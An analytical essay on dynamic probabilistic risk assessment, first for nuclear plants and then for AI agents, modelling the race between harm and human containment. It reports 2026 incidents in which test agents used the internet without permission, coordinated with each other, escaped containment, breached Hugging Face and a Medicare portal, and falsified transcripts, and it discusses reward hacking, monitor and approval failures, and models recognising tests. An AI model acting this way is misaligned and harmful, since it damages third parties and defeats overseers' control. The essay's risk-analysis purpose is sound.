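Siu reports that many PRA specialists distrust past analyses meant to prove the value of dynamic PRA, and think the whole approach is too complicated. The published comparisons justify much of the distrust, because most of the large gaps between dynamic and conventional results came from differences in assumptions. The complaint about complexity is weaker, because it does not apply to simple models such as the one for power recovery at Three Mile Island.

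Researchers' incentives help explain why the demonstrations have not persuaded more people. In Siu's experience, dynamic PRA attracts researchers partly because it is new and partly because it distinguishes their work from others', which helps an academic career. Some also prefer modelling physical mechanisms to using statistics. Simulating a control room crew may therefore make a better thesis than modelling repair times, even if the repair-time model would be more useful to a plant. Siu wants developers to choose problems more for their importance to decisions and less for their technical difficulty.

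### Prudence or inertia?

Regulators have good reason to be cautious, because plants will mostly submit analyses that support relaxing a requirement, and accepting a faulty one could make a plant less safe. New methods also tend to have faults that become apparent only later. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 used a highly simplified treatment of shared failures, which an independent review criticised three years later. Siu cites this history as a warning that unforeseen problems will probably arise when analysts use dynamic tools for real decisions.

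The same history can also be read as evidence of inertia, because static PRA improved through use and criticism. Siu finds it understandable that specialists resist changing a system that works, especially when the change needs resources and the benefit is unproven. The NRC's independent advisory body, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, has been more critical of the agency's PRA research in general. In 2014 it was concerned that wider PRA scope and new methods "have not been priorities". Two years later it recommended freeing the research staff to focus more on advancing the state of the art.

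Siu thinks the disadvantages of waiting would outweigh the savings for the NRC. The agency could fall further behind the field and miss the chance to tell developers what regulators need. It might also lose good recruits if students saw it as a guardian of the "tried and true". His modest recommendations are that the NRC give staff time to follow the field, try existing tools on suitable problems, offer to review selected projects, join international work and write a long-term research plan. The NRC has done some of this by hosting the Rockville workshop.

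A regulator is prudent to refuse to relax a safety requirement on the basis of a simulation that nobody has learned to review. Leaving the review process untested is harder to defend, since a trial review would not commit the regulator to accepting the result. For a trial, the NRC needs a plant or a designer to submit an analysis, but it could state in advance what it would look for, which would reduce the risk for the first applicant.

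### Is adoption inevitable?

Siu predicted in 2019 that wider acceptance of dynamic PRA would probably take several years but was inevitable, for reasons he described as largely non-technical. He pointed to the shift in skills from event trees to simulation as older experts retire, and to the subject's appeal to researchers and students. Many of the tools already exist, and developers are working on the remaining technical barriers. He also thought the NRC might come to value a range of models, much as forecasters compare several predicted paths for a hurricane.

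Most of these reasons suggest that future analysts will prefer simulation, not that simulation will improve decisions. The change is also slow, since a student who was 25 when Acosta and Siu published their simulation in 1993 is now 58. As static PRA experts retire, dynamic models could even become harder to approve, because a good way to check one is to see whether it reproduces the static result, and that takes people who understand static models.

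Siu qualifies the prediction, writing that the necessary changes in attitude will probably not happen quickly, "if at all", without a strong new driving force such as a major industry initiative. Seven years later there is more activity, but the NRC is not known to have accepted dynamic PRA. Framatome, a French reactor manufacturer, included a section called "The Need for Dynamic PRA" in its slides for a July 2026 conference. Siu gave no date, so the prediction has not failed, but "several years" is starting to look optimistic.

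Dynamic PRA could be useful for plant security, where timing is central because guards have to stop intruders before they reach vital equipment. Siu notes that simulation has informed decisions about crew sizes on advanced warships, and that people have proposed similar tools for deciding how many guards a nuclear plant needs. The American Nuclear Society's (2025) programme for its June conference lists an Idaho paper on a dynamic method for assessing physical security at light water reactors, the most common type.

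Dynamic PRA may have a better chance of adoption for advanced reactors, because a new design has no existing static model to replace. Many of these designs rely on passive cooling, which can fail through gradual changes in flow and temperature. Siu thinks the extremely low risk estimates for some of these designs raise the question of whether conditions missing from the PRA matter. The usual classification of outcomes as safe or damaged can also suit these designs poorly. In a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, overheating fuel releases radioactive material gradually, and specialists disagree about what "core damage" means for this type of reactor.

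Dang and colleagues report that designers of new reactors in some countries now use PRA more directly in their work. But participants in a 2022 symposium on unusual reactor designs concluded that current PRA methods still generally apply to them. A designer who wants a licence soon has good reason to choose the method reviewers already know.

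## Do timing and order decide how AI failures end?

Timing decides the outcome of some AI failures, mainly those in which a system acts over hours or days while people can still stop it. It matters much less when a single reply causes the harm, or when the system finishes before anyone could react. The claim that AI failures are unusually sensitive to time is most plausible for AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as running code or searching the web. An agent can work much faster than a person, and many copies can work at once, so the people responsible may have only minutes to respond, while a reactor crew has hours.

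### A race between harm and containment

Suppose an agent starts doing something its operator did not intend. It will cause serious harm after some time unless someone contains it first, which means noticing the problem, deciding to act and stopping the agent. Assume that the two times are independent and exponential, so that the chance of either event in the next minute does not depend on how long the agent has been running. If *h* is the mean time to harm and *c* is the mean time to containment, the calculation for a crew racing the clock becomes very simple:

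P(harm first) = ∫ (1/h) e^(−t/h) e^(−t/c) dt = c / (c + h), from t = 0 to ∞

The first part of the integral is the probability density of harm at time *t*, and e^(−t/c) is the probability that nobody has contained the agent by then.

If containment takes 2 hours on average and harm takes 20, harm comes first in 2/22, or 9%, of cases. If harm takes 2 hours on average, it comes first in 50% of cases, and if it takes 12 minutes, 91%. The monitor and the staff are the same in all three cases. An event tree with a single branch for "monitoring contains the agent" gives that branch a fixed probability, which is valid for only one speed of harm. An analyst who tests the monitor on agents that need 20 hours would record a 9% failure rate. If the developer then switches to a model that needs 12 minutes, the tree understates the risk tenfold.

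A static tree can correct this with a branch for each speed. Suppose 80% of failures take 20 hours on average to cause harm, 15% take 2 hours and 5% take 12 minutes. Weighting the three results by these shares gives a 19% chance that harm comes first. An analyst who averages the times to harm before using the formula would get 16.3 hours and a chance of 11%, because the slow failures dominate the average.

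The exponential assumption also matters. An agent may need to complete several steps before it can do harm, and staff may respond after a fairly regular delay. The table compares the basic formula with two variants. In one, harm requires five steps in a row, each taking a fifth of the total time on average. In the other, harm takes one step and containment always takes 2 hours.

| Mean time to harm | Basic formula | Five steps to harm | Containment after exactly 2 hours |
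|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 9% | 0.4% | 10% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 40% | 63% |
| 12 minutes | 91% | 91% | Over 99.9% |

The number of steps changes the result by a factor of about 22 for slow failures, because each step gives the staff another chance to intervene, but it makes almost no difference for fast failures.

Speeding up the response also helps proportionally less against fast failures. Halving the containment time to 1 hour lowers the chance from 9% to 5% for the 20-hour agent, but only from 91% to 83% for the 12-minute agent. To lower the chance to 9% for the 12-minute agent, staff would have to contain it in 1.2 minutes on average. People can't reliably read an alert, understand it and act in that time, so the operator would need an automatic stop or a safeguard that works before the agent acts.

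### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The first date comes from *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times about an independent researcher's findings.

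| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the start of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Agents begin probing Hugging Face | −59 |
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission | −46 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test run continue | −14 |
| 5 July | After another alert, OpenAI takes the affected system offline | −6 |
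| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests | −4 |
| 8 July | Agents regain access to the internet | −3 |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face | 0 to +2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it | +5 |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI again | +8 |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its agents and begins to contain them | +9 |

The agents moved quickly, but a faster alarm on 27 June would have changed little, because the staff who received it decided that the run could continue. The model should therefore also include the probability that staff act on an alert. If alerts come every 2 hours on average and staff stop the run after one in four, the mean containment time is 8 hours. For the 20-hour agent, the chance that harm comes first then rises from 9% to 29%.

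The basic formula also assumes that containment is permanent, but OpenAI's response of 5 July held for only about three days. If each containment has a 50% chance of failing and restarting the race, the 9% becomes 17%. An analyst could add both corrections to a static tree after learning from this incident that they matter.

Other people might have stopped the attack earlier. The researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller told Reuters that noticing the activity in May could have prevented the July attack. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. But an earlier response might not have stopped the attack, since the agents got out again after OpenAI responded on 5 July.

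Two organisations were also trying to contain the same agents at different speeds. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems. But OpenAI's agents were still running, and on 19 July, six days after the attack ended, they gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's delay therefore allowed the breach of its own systems, though it made no difference to the harm to Hugging Face.

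The two times in the formula may not be independent either. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, another Reuters story, carried by The Standard, OpenAI often runs several tests at once, which produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. If more agents do harm sooner and create more records to read, containment tends to take longest when harm happens soonest. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

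These delays occurred in tests for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. OpenAI later found that a review system from its products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. Containment could therefore be faster for a released model, if someone acts on the flags.

### Harm that was over before anyone looked

The Medicare failure happened much faster, and the response took much longer. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the access to 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, puts it at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June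 in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. OpenAI emailed the government agency responsible on 10 September, 29 days later, and the agency took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the access. OpenAI attributed the gap between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

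The times in the documents suggest that the access took about an hour. If so, a monitor that needed one day would have been too late to prevent it, as would one that needed 54 days. The delay still mattered because the portal stayed vulnerable for 88 days, and someone else could have used the same weakness. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records.

The breaches that Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed on 30 July went unnoticed for even longer. Its models had gained access to three organisations' systems during security tests. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an automatically generated incident summary, dates the breaches to between April and July. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that they came to light in a review of more than 141,000 test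 runs, prompted by the attack on Hugging Face.

A competitor's accident prompted that review, which Anthropic began on 23 July. It stopped all its security tests the same day and had identified all three incidents by the next, although the earliest breaches had gone undiscovered for about 12 to 16 weeks. It notified the organisations on 27 July. The State of AI, a news site, reports that two of the three had not noticed the intrusions themselves. In a model of this case, the containment time would depend almost entirely on what prompts a company to search its records.

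Later reports suggest that harm can happen much faster. In Bureau of AI's *AI agent swarm reportedly bypassed MFA*, the security specialist David Kennedy describes an attack in which AI agents copied a company's data and encrypted its file system within 14 minutes. The company noticed after about four and a half hours. If these times were typical, the formula would give a 95% chance that harm comes first. But nobody has independently verified the account, and it appears to describe a deliberate attack that used AI, not an AI system that went wrong.

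In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* that agents had reached some of Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Foresite, a security company, cites figures from the consultancy Mandiant that put the median time before a victim detects an ordinary intrusion at 14 days, and at nine days for ransomware, in which attackers encrypt data and demand payment. These figures suggest that many organisations would not notice a 12-hour intrusion until it was over, though they are weak evidence of how fast a company could respond to an agent it was watching closely.

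### When something must exist before the action

If a person must approve each risky action, the agent has to wait, so its speed no longer affects the chance of harm. If reviewers wrongly approve 5% of harmful actions, the chance of harm from one such action is 5% whether the agent would have needed 20 hours or 12 minutes. With monitoring, the chance is 9% for the slow agent and 91% for the fast one, so requiring approval reduces the risk only a little for the slow agent but about 18-fold for the fast one.

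This is an effect of order, but the factor-of-2 limit for two interchangeable safeguards does not apply, because an approval that arrives after the action cannot prevent it. A static tree can easily represent this effect as a branch before the action.

An approval step can become sensitive to speed again if the agent sends requests faster than people can judge them. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes 17,600 actions over four and a half days, about 160 an hour. One reviewer approving every action would have had 22 seconds for each, without breaks. The 5% error rate would probably rise at that pace, so an analyst would need to know how it changes with workload, or limit approval to the few actions that could do serious harm.

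Records that the agent can't alter also have to be in place before it starts work. In July, Anthropic could find breaches from April only because it had kept its transcripts, and OpenAI found the Medicare access by searching old runs. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were falsified.

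### Agents that speed each other up

Many agents can be dangerous together even if each is slow and none affects the others. If *n* independent agents each take *h* hours on average to cause harm, the first harm comes after *h*/*n* hours on average. With a containment time of 2 hours for the whole group and 20 hours to harm for each agent:

| Number of agents | Mean time to the first harm | Chance that harm comes first |
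|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 hours | 9% |
| 10 | 2 hours | 50% |
| 100 | 12 minutes | 91% |

A hundred slow agents are therefore as hard to contain as one fast agent. This is still an effect of speed, which an analyst can calculate without a simulation.

A separate effect is that one agent's actions change what the others are likely to do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the Hugging Face attack as a hack that agents coordinated over several days on a shared message board. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, all in separate test environments. They reached a first shared result within 4 hours. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to the noze summary, and the group exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

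A static model that treated the environments as isolated would have been badly wrong here. If each agent had, for illustration, a 1% chance of joining an attack on its own, the expected number among 1,200 would be 12, and the chance of 700 would be practically zero. Once agents can read each other's messages, the first few to join raise the probability that the rest will. This is the same kind of dependence as in the flooded-room example, except that the probability keeps changing as more agents join.

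An analyst could put a single "agents coordinate" event in a static tree, but it would be harder to give that event one probability, because it depends on how many agents are running, how long they have been able to communicate, and how soon somebody notices. These conditions also interact, since coordination shortens the time to harm while the extra activity may hide the problem or reveal it. Simulation has its strongest advantage over static trees here, but the July incident does not show that a simulation would have predicted the coordination, because the modellers would first have had to include a way for supposedly isolated agents to communicate.

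### Failures for which the clock hardly matters

If a chatbot gives someone dangerous medical advice in a single reply, a risk model doesn't need to track the timing of events within that incident. The reply either goes out or a filter blocks it, and the main quantities are the number of such requests and the probability of a bad answer. Time matters only through the number of replies. If a chatbot answers 10 million questions a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it gives 10 dangerous answers a day, so withdrawing it after three days allows 30 and after six days 60. Static PRA handles this the same way it handles a diesel generator's hourly failure rate over its mission time.

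An agent can also do slow, repetitive harm. TechRadar's *«Jeg har lekket hemmeligheter»* (Norwegian for "I have leaked secrets") describes a coding assistant that exposed a company's passwords in 10 sessions over three weeks. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells security products. Each session sent the passwords to an outside AI service. The passwords already needed replacing after the first session, and the order of the other nine made no difference. Noticing sooner would have reduced the number of exposures, and three weeks was plenty of time to notice.

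A flaw that a model acquires in training exists before an incident begins, so a faster response during use cannot change whether the model has it. Testing before release should check for such flaws. OpenAI's investigation found that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour behind the July incident, because models sometimes received rewards after using methods their trainers had not intended.

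All copies of a model share its flaws, as two diesel generators can share bad fuel. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a flaw that leads an agent to cause harm after 20 hours on average, and that agents without it are harmless. With 100 agents and a 2-hour containment time, flawed agents have a 91% chance of causing harm before they are contained, so the overall chance of harm is about 9%. An analyst who wrongly assumed that each agent had its own independent 10% chance of being flawed would get about 49%, overstating the chance of any harm fivefold. The same analyst would also conclude that all 100 agents being flawed is practically impossible, when the true chance is 10%. The standard static treatment of shared faults corrects both errors without a timing model.

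### How many failures fit the timing claim?

The table sorts failures by what a faster response could change.

| Type of failure | What mostly decides the outcome | Would a faster response help? |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice in one reply | Whether a filter blocks the reply | Only by reducing the number of later replies |
| Repeated exposure of the same secrets | Whether the first exposure happens | Little |
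| Flaw from training | Whether tests find it before release | Not with the flaw itself, but possibly with the harm it leads to |
| Harm within minutes or an hour | Whether an approval or block comes before the action | Only if the response is automatic |
| Harm after many steps over hours or days | Whether someone notices and acts in time | Yes |
| Harm by agents that influence each other | Whether someone breaks the contact early | Yes, and more so the earlier it comes |

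One incident can belong in several rows. The Hugging Face attack, for example, involved a possible flaw from training, many steps over several days, and agents that influenced each other. It is also the only 2026 case above whose public dates show repeated chances to step in before the main harm. The Medicare access apparently ended too quickly for that, and the dates of Anthropic's three breaches are not precise enough to tell.

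Nobody appears to have counted what share of known AI incidents depended on timing. The closest figure is a median of 70 days from an agent's first action to public disclosure. It comes from a ledger kept by Manifold Security, which sells AI security products. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes the ledger, which covers 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended.

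That figure measures how long companies take to publish, not how long they take to contain an agent. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face 10 days after the attack began and one day after it started to contain its agents. To sort the 59 incidents, a researcher would need to know when the harm was complete, when somebody could first have noticed, and whether stopping the agent then would have prevented the harm. The companies fully disclosed the root cause in only 24% of the incidents, or about 14.

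The ledger also covers only harmful actions by agents, so it leaves out dangerous advice from chatbots. Even a complete count based on it would probably overstate how much AI failures as a whole depend on timing.

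## Would dynamic risk models of AI systems be worth building?

Simple dynamic risk models would probably be worth building for decisions about how to supervise an AI agent. Such a model needs little more than how fast the agent can do harm and how fast people can stop it, both of which can be estimated from tests. Large simulations are harder to justify now, because many of the basic probabilities are poorly known and developers replace their AI models quickly. Only a few quantitative risk models of AI exist, and most leave out how an incident unfolds.

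### How existing models treat time

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016), an early attempt to model AI risk, uses a fault tree to show how an AI system far more capable than people could cause a catastrophe. An ordinary fault tree leaves out how long each step takes. That was reasonable in 2016, when no such system existed and nobody could measure its speed.

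*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto and colleagues, applies the nuclear industry's risk assessment methods to current AI systems. Assessors trace paths from features of a system to harm in society and place each risk in a band. Correcting for timing would change the result only if it moved a risk into another band.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, describes most current models as snapshots. A typical model of AI misuse follows one likely attack against one assumed level of defence. Real attacks can last for weeks while attackers and defenders react to each other, and their methods change from month to month.

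Analysts could include these reactions, but that would make the model larger. One leading proposal uses a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain quantities and gives the probability of each one based on those it depends on. The links can't form a loop, so if an attacker and a defender react to each other, the network needs a separate copy of both for each time step.

A model with five uncertain quantities has 10 pairs that might be correlated. Copying all five for each month of a year gives 60 quantities and 1,770 pairs. If the same rules link every month to the next, the analyst has to estimate only the 10 pairs within a month and 25 links between consecutive months, but that is still three and a half times the original number. Jackson and colleagues note that most current models assume their parameters are independent, which they think is rarely justified, so many analysts haven't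 yet dealt with the 10 pairs in the original model.

### Where time enters a model of ransomware

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has published some of the most detailed figures. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyber attacks and estimated how much AI would increase the harm from each. Every model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

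In one of the nine, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees, steal their data, encrypt their files and demand a ransom. The table gives the estimates for attackers who get no significant help from AI, with ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

| Factor | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Groups making this kind of attack | 10 | 1–40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75–500 |
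| Probability of success | About 10% | not given here |

Multiplying the best estimates gives about 200 successful attacks a year.

Time affects the risk estimate through the number of attempts a group can make. Murray and colleagues estimated that an average attempt takes about five person-days, since half of all attempts fail within a day. At that rate, six people working full-time could make six attempts a week. Murray and colleagues thought a group of ten could not manage this in practice, so they halved the figure to three a week, or about 150 a year. They settled on 200 a year after comparing this figure with two higher ones. If AI speeds up the work, a group can make more attempts, and the estimated harm rises in proportion.

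The probability of success does not account for time, because the steps in the model have no duration. It is the product of the probabilities of the individual steps, such as getting in, gaining administrator rights and copying the data, each estimated on the condition that the previous step worked. The researchers left out the step of evading the victim's defences, though they acknowledge that a group that is noticed would probably be thrown out before reaching its goal. They assume that the probabilities of the other steps already cover evasion.

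They also cite figures that would let an analyst model the race. One security company found that attackers took about 17 hours on average to reach the ransom stage. If victims noticed an intrusion after 24 hours on average (an invented figure), and both times were exponentially distributed, as in the earlier containment example, the attackers would finish first in 24/41, or 59%, of cases.

If AI halves the attackers' time to 8.5 hours, they finish first in 74% of cases. A model that counts only attempts would predict twice as many successful attacks, while one that also includes the race would predict about 2.5 times as many.

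The extra factor of 1.26 is small compared with the uncertainty in the rest of the model. The range for the number of groups alone spans a factor of 40. The researchers also had language models play security experts, and the human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were sometimes more than ten times higher than the simulated ones. Modelling the race would therefore change the annual total too little to detect.

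Modelling time matters more for choosing a defence. If victims notice intrusions after an average of 12 hours instead of 24, attackers who need an average of 17 hours finish first in 41% of cases instead of 59%, and successful attacks fall by almost a third. A model without detection time does not capture this reduction unless experts revise the probabilities of the attack steps. Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions and see more value in comparisons, such as which mitigation to pay for first. These comparisons can be wrong if the model leaves out time and one of the mitigations works by changing how quickly something happens.

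The researchers state that they did not model how defenders would respond to AI-assisted attacks, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders, and that they assume attackers can get past an AI model's safeguards. Both choices raise the risk estimates. Jackson and colleagues point to a bias in the opposite direction. Selected scenarios cover only part of the risk, so estimates based on them may be a lower bound.

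### Models that follow an agent step by step

Some newer work does represent the course of a failure. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, use a continuous-time Markov model, in which a system moves between a few states at set rates and the next move depends only on the present state. Their agent can be safe, compromised, detected, contained, recovered or in a catastrophe. The analyst chooses a period and calculates the probability of catastrophe by its end, once with the safeguards and once without. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the effectiveness of the safeguards, K, and the final risk score is

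risk = (frequency × reachability × exploitability × severity × amplification) / K

Only K comes from the dynamic model. The other five factors are fixed numbers, as in a static assessment.

One worked case is a warehouse robot whose corrupted sensor data could lead to a collision. Its probability of catastrophe over 0.75 seconds is 0.506 and K is 1.527, so the probability without the safeguards would be about 0.77. The other case is a bank's agent that processes loan documents, which has a probability of catastrophe of 0.223 over the same period and a K of 1.339. Karim and colleagues say that the question for the robot is "whether containment outruns escalation".

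The length of the period modeled matters as much here as mission time does for a diesel generator. The researchers add a penalty for time the agent spends in a degraded state that no one can see. Over 0.75 seconds this penalty is negligible, even for the bank. In a separate case, a 12-hour hospital shift, it is the largest part of the score. A bank that checks its loan agent once a day would therefore learn little from modeling only the agent's first second of operation.

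The transition rates are also expert judgements, not measurements, and the researchers say that the scores are useful only for comparison. Their 5,000 simulated histories show how uncertainty in those judgements affects the results, but not whether the judgements are right.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) instead describes a method for building a Markov chain from records of an agent's runs. The method groups similar steps into states such as "planning" or "reading a tool's result", then counts how often each state leads to another, to success or to failure. The chain gives the probability that the agent succeeds within a given number of steps. The method also tests whether the chain fits, for instance by checking whether the next state depends on more than the current one.

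The researchers fitted chains to half of the runs in seven controlled data sets and compared the predictions with the other half. The predicted and observed success rates differed by at most 5.3 percentage points. The researchers have not yet tested the method on raw runs from the widely used benchmarks for coding and customer service agents, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

Two features limit its use for safety. It measures time in steps, but a person who has to stop an agent needs to know how many minutes they have. It also handles rare events badly. To avoid probabilities of zero, the method adds one imaginary observation to every possible transition. With five states, there are seven possible next outcomes, including success and failure. If the agent passes through a state 20 times and never fails there, the method estimates the chance of failure at 1/27, or 3.7%. After 1,000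 visits without a failure, the estimate would be about 0.1%. Both estimates come entirely from the imaginary observation, which is acceptable for a failed refund but not for a catastrophe.

A third approach updates the risk estimate while the system is running. *CENTRY* (2026) treats risk as a hidden state that an assessor infers from evidence, and attributes it to sources such as data, hardware and the model itself. This is closer to monitoring than to PRA because it estimates the system's current risk, whereas a licensing decision depends on what could happen later.

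### The case for building them

The best argument for dynamic risk models of AI systems is that analysts can collect data that nuclear analysts lack. A tester can run an AI agent a thousand times in a copy of its working environment and record every action with a time stamp, whereas nuclear analysts cannot repeatedly melt down a reactor to see how crews respond. At a hypothetical $10 per run, the thousand runs would cost $10,000, far less than one peer review of a static nuclear PRA.

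When an agent works only with software, analysts also avoid the most expensive part of a dynamic PRA, the simulation code. Reactor analysts need a thermal-hydraulic code, which brings its own errors, because they can't run tests on the plant itself. Analysts of a software agent can test the real agent on a close copy of the real software. They can then hold back some runs and check the model against them, as the Markov chain researchers did. Nuclear PRAs, whether static or dynamic, can't be checked this way for a whole accident.

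Dynamic methods would also face less competition in AI than they did in the nuclear industry, where plants already had static models. Jackson and colleagues report no consensus on whether fault trees, event trees or Bayesian networks suit AI best. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term. Jackson and colleagues also warn that choices about a model's structure are hard to revise later, which is an argument for including time from the start.

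An AI developer may release a faster agent within months, which strengthens the case for dynamic risk models. A reactor design stays much the same for decades, so an analyst can correct a time limit once, but a time limit for an AI agent may need correcting with each faster release. If the risk model includes the agent's speed as an input, the analyst has to replace only that number.

### What repeated runs cannot supply

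Developers and testers often make too few runs to use this advantage. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, one model completed a simulated 32-step cyber attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, a ninefold range that is wider than most of the timing errors in the earlier examples.

A newer checkpoint, or saved version of the model, succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later, with an interval of 26% to 88%. If the two versions were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. About 80 attempts would be enough to measure a 30% success rate to within 10 percentage points. The small sample is therefore a reason to run more tests before building a more detailed model, but a weak argument against dynamic models in general.

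Success rates on long tasks can also change fast. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attack, a model with a 30% success rate gets each step right 96.3% of the time, and a model with a 60% success rate gets each step right 98.4% of the time. An improvement of about two percentage points per step, too small to notice in a short test, doubles the chance of a complete attack.

The estimates therefore go out of date quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the leading model keeps its lead for a median of about seven weeks. In SaferAI's study, each human expert had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, and Murray and colleagues say the process takes weeks or months. A risk model that depends on experts could describe outdated AI by the time it is ready, and one with more parameters would take longer.

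This objection applies more to some risk models than others. An analyst who estimates an agent's speed from test runs can repeat the tests on a new version within days. The time staff need to respond to an alert changes slowly, so it doesn't have to be measured again for each release. The seven-week figure also describes the frontier, and a company may keep using an older agent for much longer. Jackson and colleagues report general agreement that important new evidence, such as a much more capable AI model, should trigger an update, so that analysts don't wait for a fixed date.

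SaferAI's risk models are also a partial answer. They link each factor to one of two benchmarks, Cybench or BountyBench, so a user can enter a new AI model's scores without asking the experts again. But once an AI model solves every task in both benchmarks, a better one gets the same scores and the same estimated risk.

The most serious difficulty is that an agent may behave differently in use than in testing. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) gives the example of a railway system that detects people on the tracks with 99.9999% reliability. That figure applies to people in the expected operating environment, and a different environment would need a new figure. Participants at the workshop raised the further problem that an AI model may recognise that it is being tested.

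More runs don't correct for an agent that behaves more carefully in tests than in use. Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 10 of 1,000 test runs, which gives an interval of 0.5% to 1.8%. If its true rate in use is 5%, that interval is narrow but wrong. Ten runs would at least have given an interval wide enough to leave the analyst unsure.

Jackson and colleagues report that workshop participants doubted that the present data justify more complex models, because complexity can give a false sense of accuracy. The nuclear comparisons support this doubt, since the assumptions in those studies usually mattered more than the method.

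### Should a person approve irreversible actions?

An example with invented numbers shows how much each kind of model adds to a decision. Suppose a company uses an agent to manage its customers' databases. The agent takes about 20,000 irreversible actions a year, such as permanent deletions. About twice a year, it goes wrong and heads towards a deletion that would cost $1 million. A monitor alerts staff, who try to stop it in time. The company could also require a person to approve every irreversible action. Reviewers would spend three minutes on each action and miss 5% of harmful requests. Their time and the resulting delays would cost $300,000 a year.

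The company's existing static event tree assigns a 10% chance that staff will fail to stop the agent, based on tests of an earlier version that took 18 hours on average to do harm, while staff needed 2 hours to stop it. At that probability, the expected loss is $200,000 a year. Approval costs more than that, so it would not be worthwhile even if reviewers never made a mistake.

The new version needs only 4 hours on average. The containment formula from the previous section, a two-variable timing model, gives a 33% chance that harm comes first. The expected loss rises to $667,000 a year, and approval now costs less than half of what it saves.

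A full simulation would add details such as tired reviewers, requests that pile up and several agents working at once. Suppose it gives failure rates of 40% for the monitor and 12% for the reviewers.

| Method | Monitoring fails | Reviewer misses the request | Yearly loss with monitoring alone | Yearly loss and cost with approval added | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static tree with old test results | 10% | 5% | $200,000 | $310,000 | Monitoring alone |
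| Two-variable timing model | 33% | 5% | $667,000 | $333,000 | Approval |
| Full simulation | 40% | 12% | $800,000 | $396,000 | Approval |

Unlike the simulation, the timing model changes the company's decision. The company can also use it to decide when to reconsider, since approval pays for itself whenever the agent needs less than about 11 hours on average. An analyst could put the 33% into the static tree and reach the same conclusion, so the company needs the timing calculation but not a new kind of risk assessment.

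Twenty timed test runs would be enough to estimate the agent's speed. If the times are exponential and average 4 hours, the 95% interval is 2.7 to 6.5 hours, well below 11. The shape of the distribution matters more. If harm requires five steps in a row, the chance that harm comes first falls from 33% to 19%, and approval is better by only about $50,000 a year, so choosing the wrong option would cost little. The same test runs would also reveal the shape, because five-step times vary much less than exponential ones.

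The runs have to show an agent going wrong, which is rare. If it happens twice in 5,000 tasks, testers would need about 50,000 ordinary runs to see it 20 times. They would probably have to provoke it instead, for example by planting misleading instructions, but a tricked agent may work faster or slower than one that goes wrong by itself. The company should compare the test times with those from any real incidents it has had.

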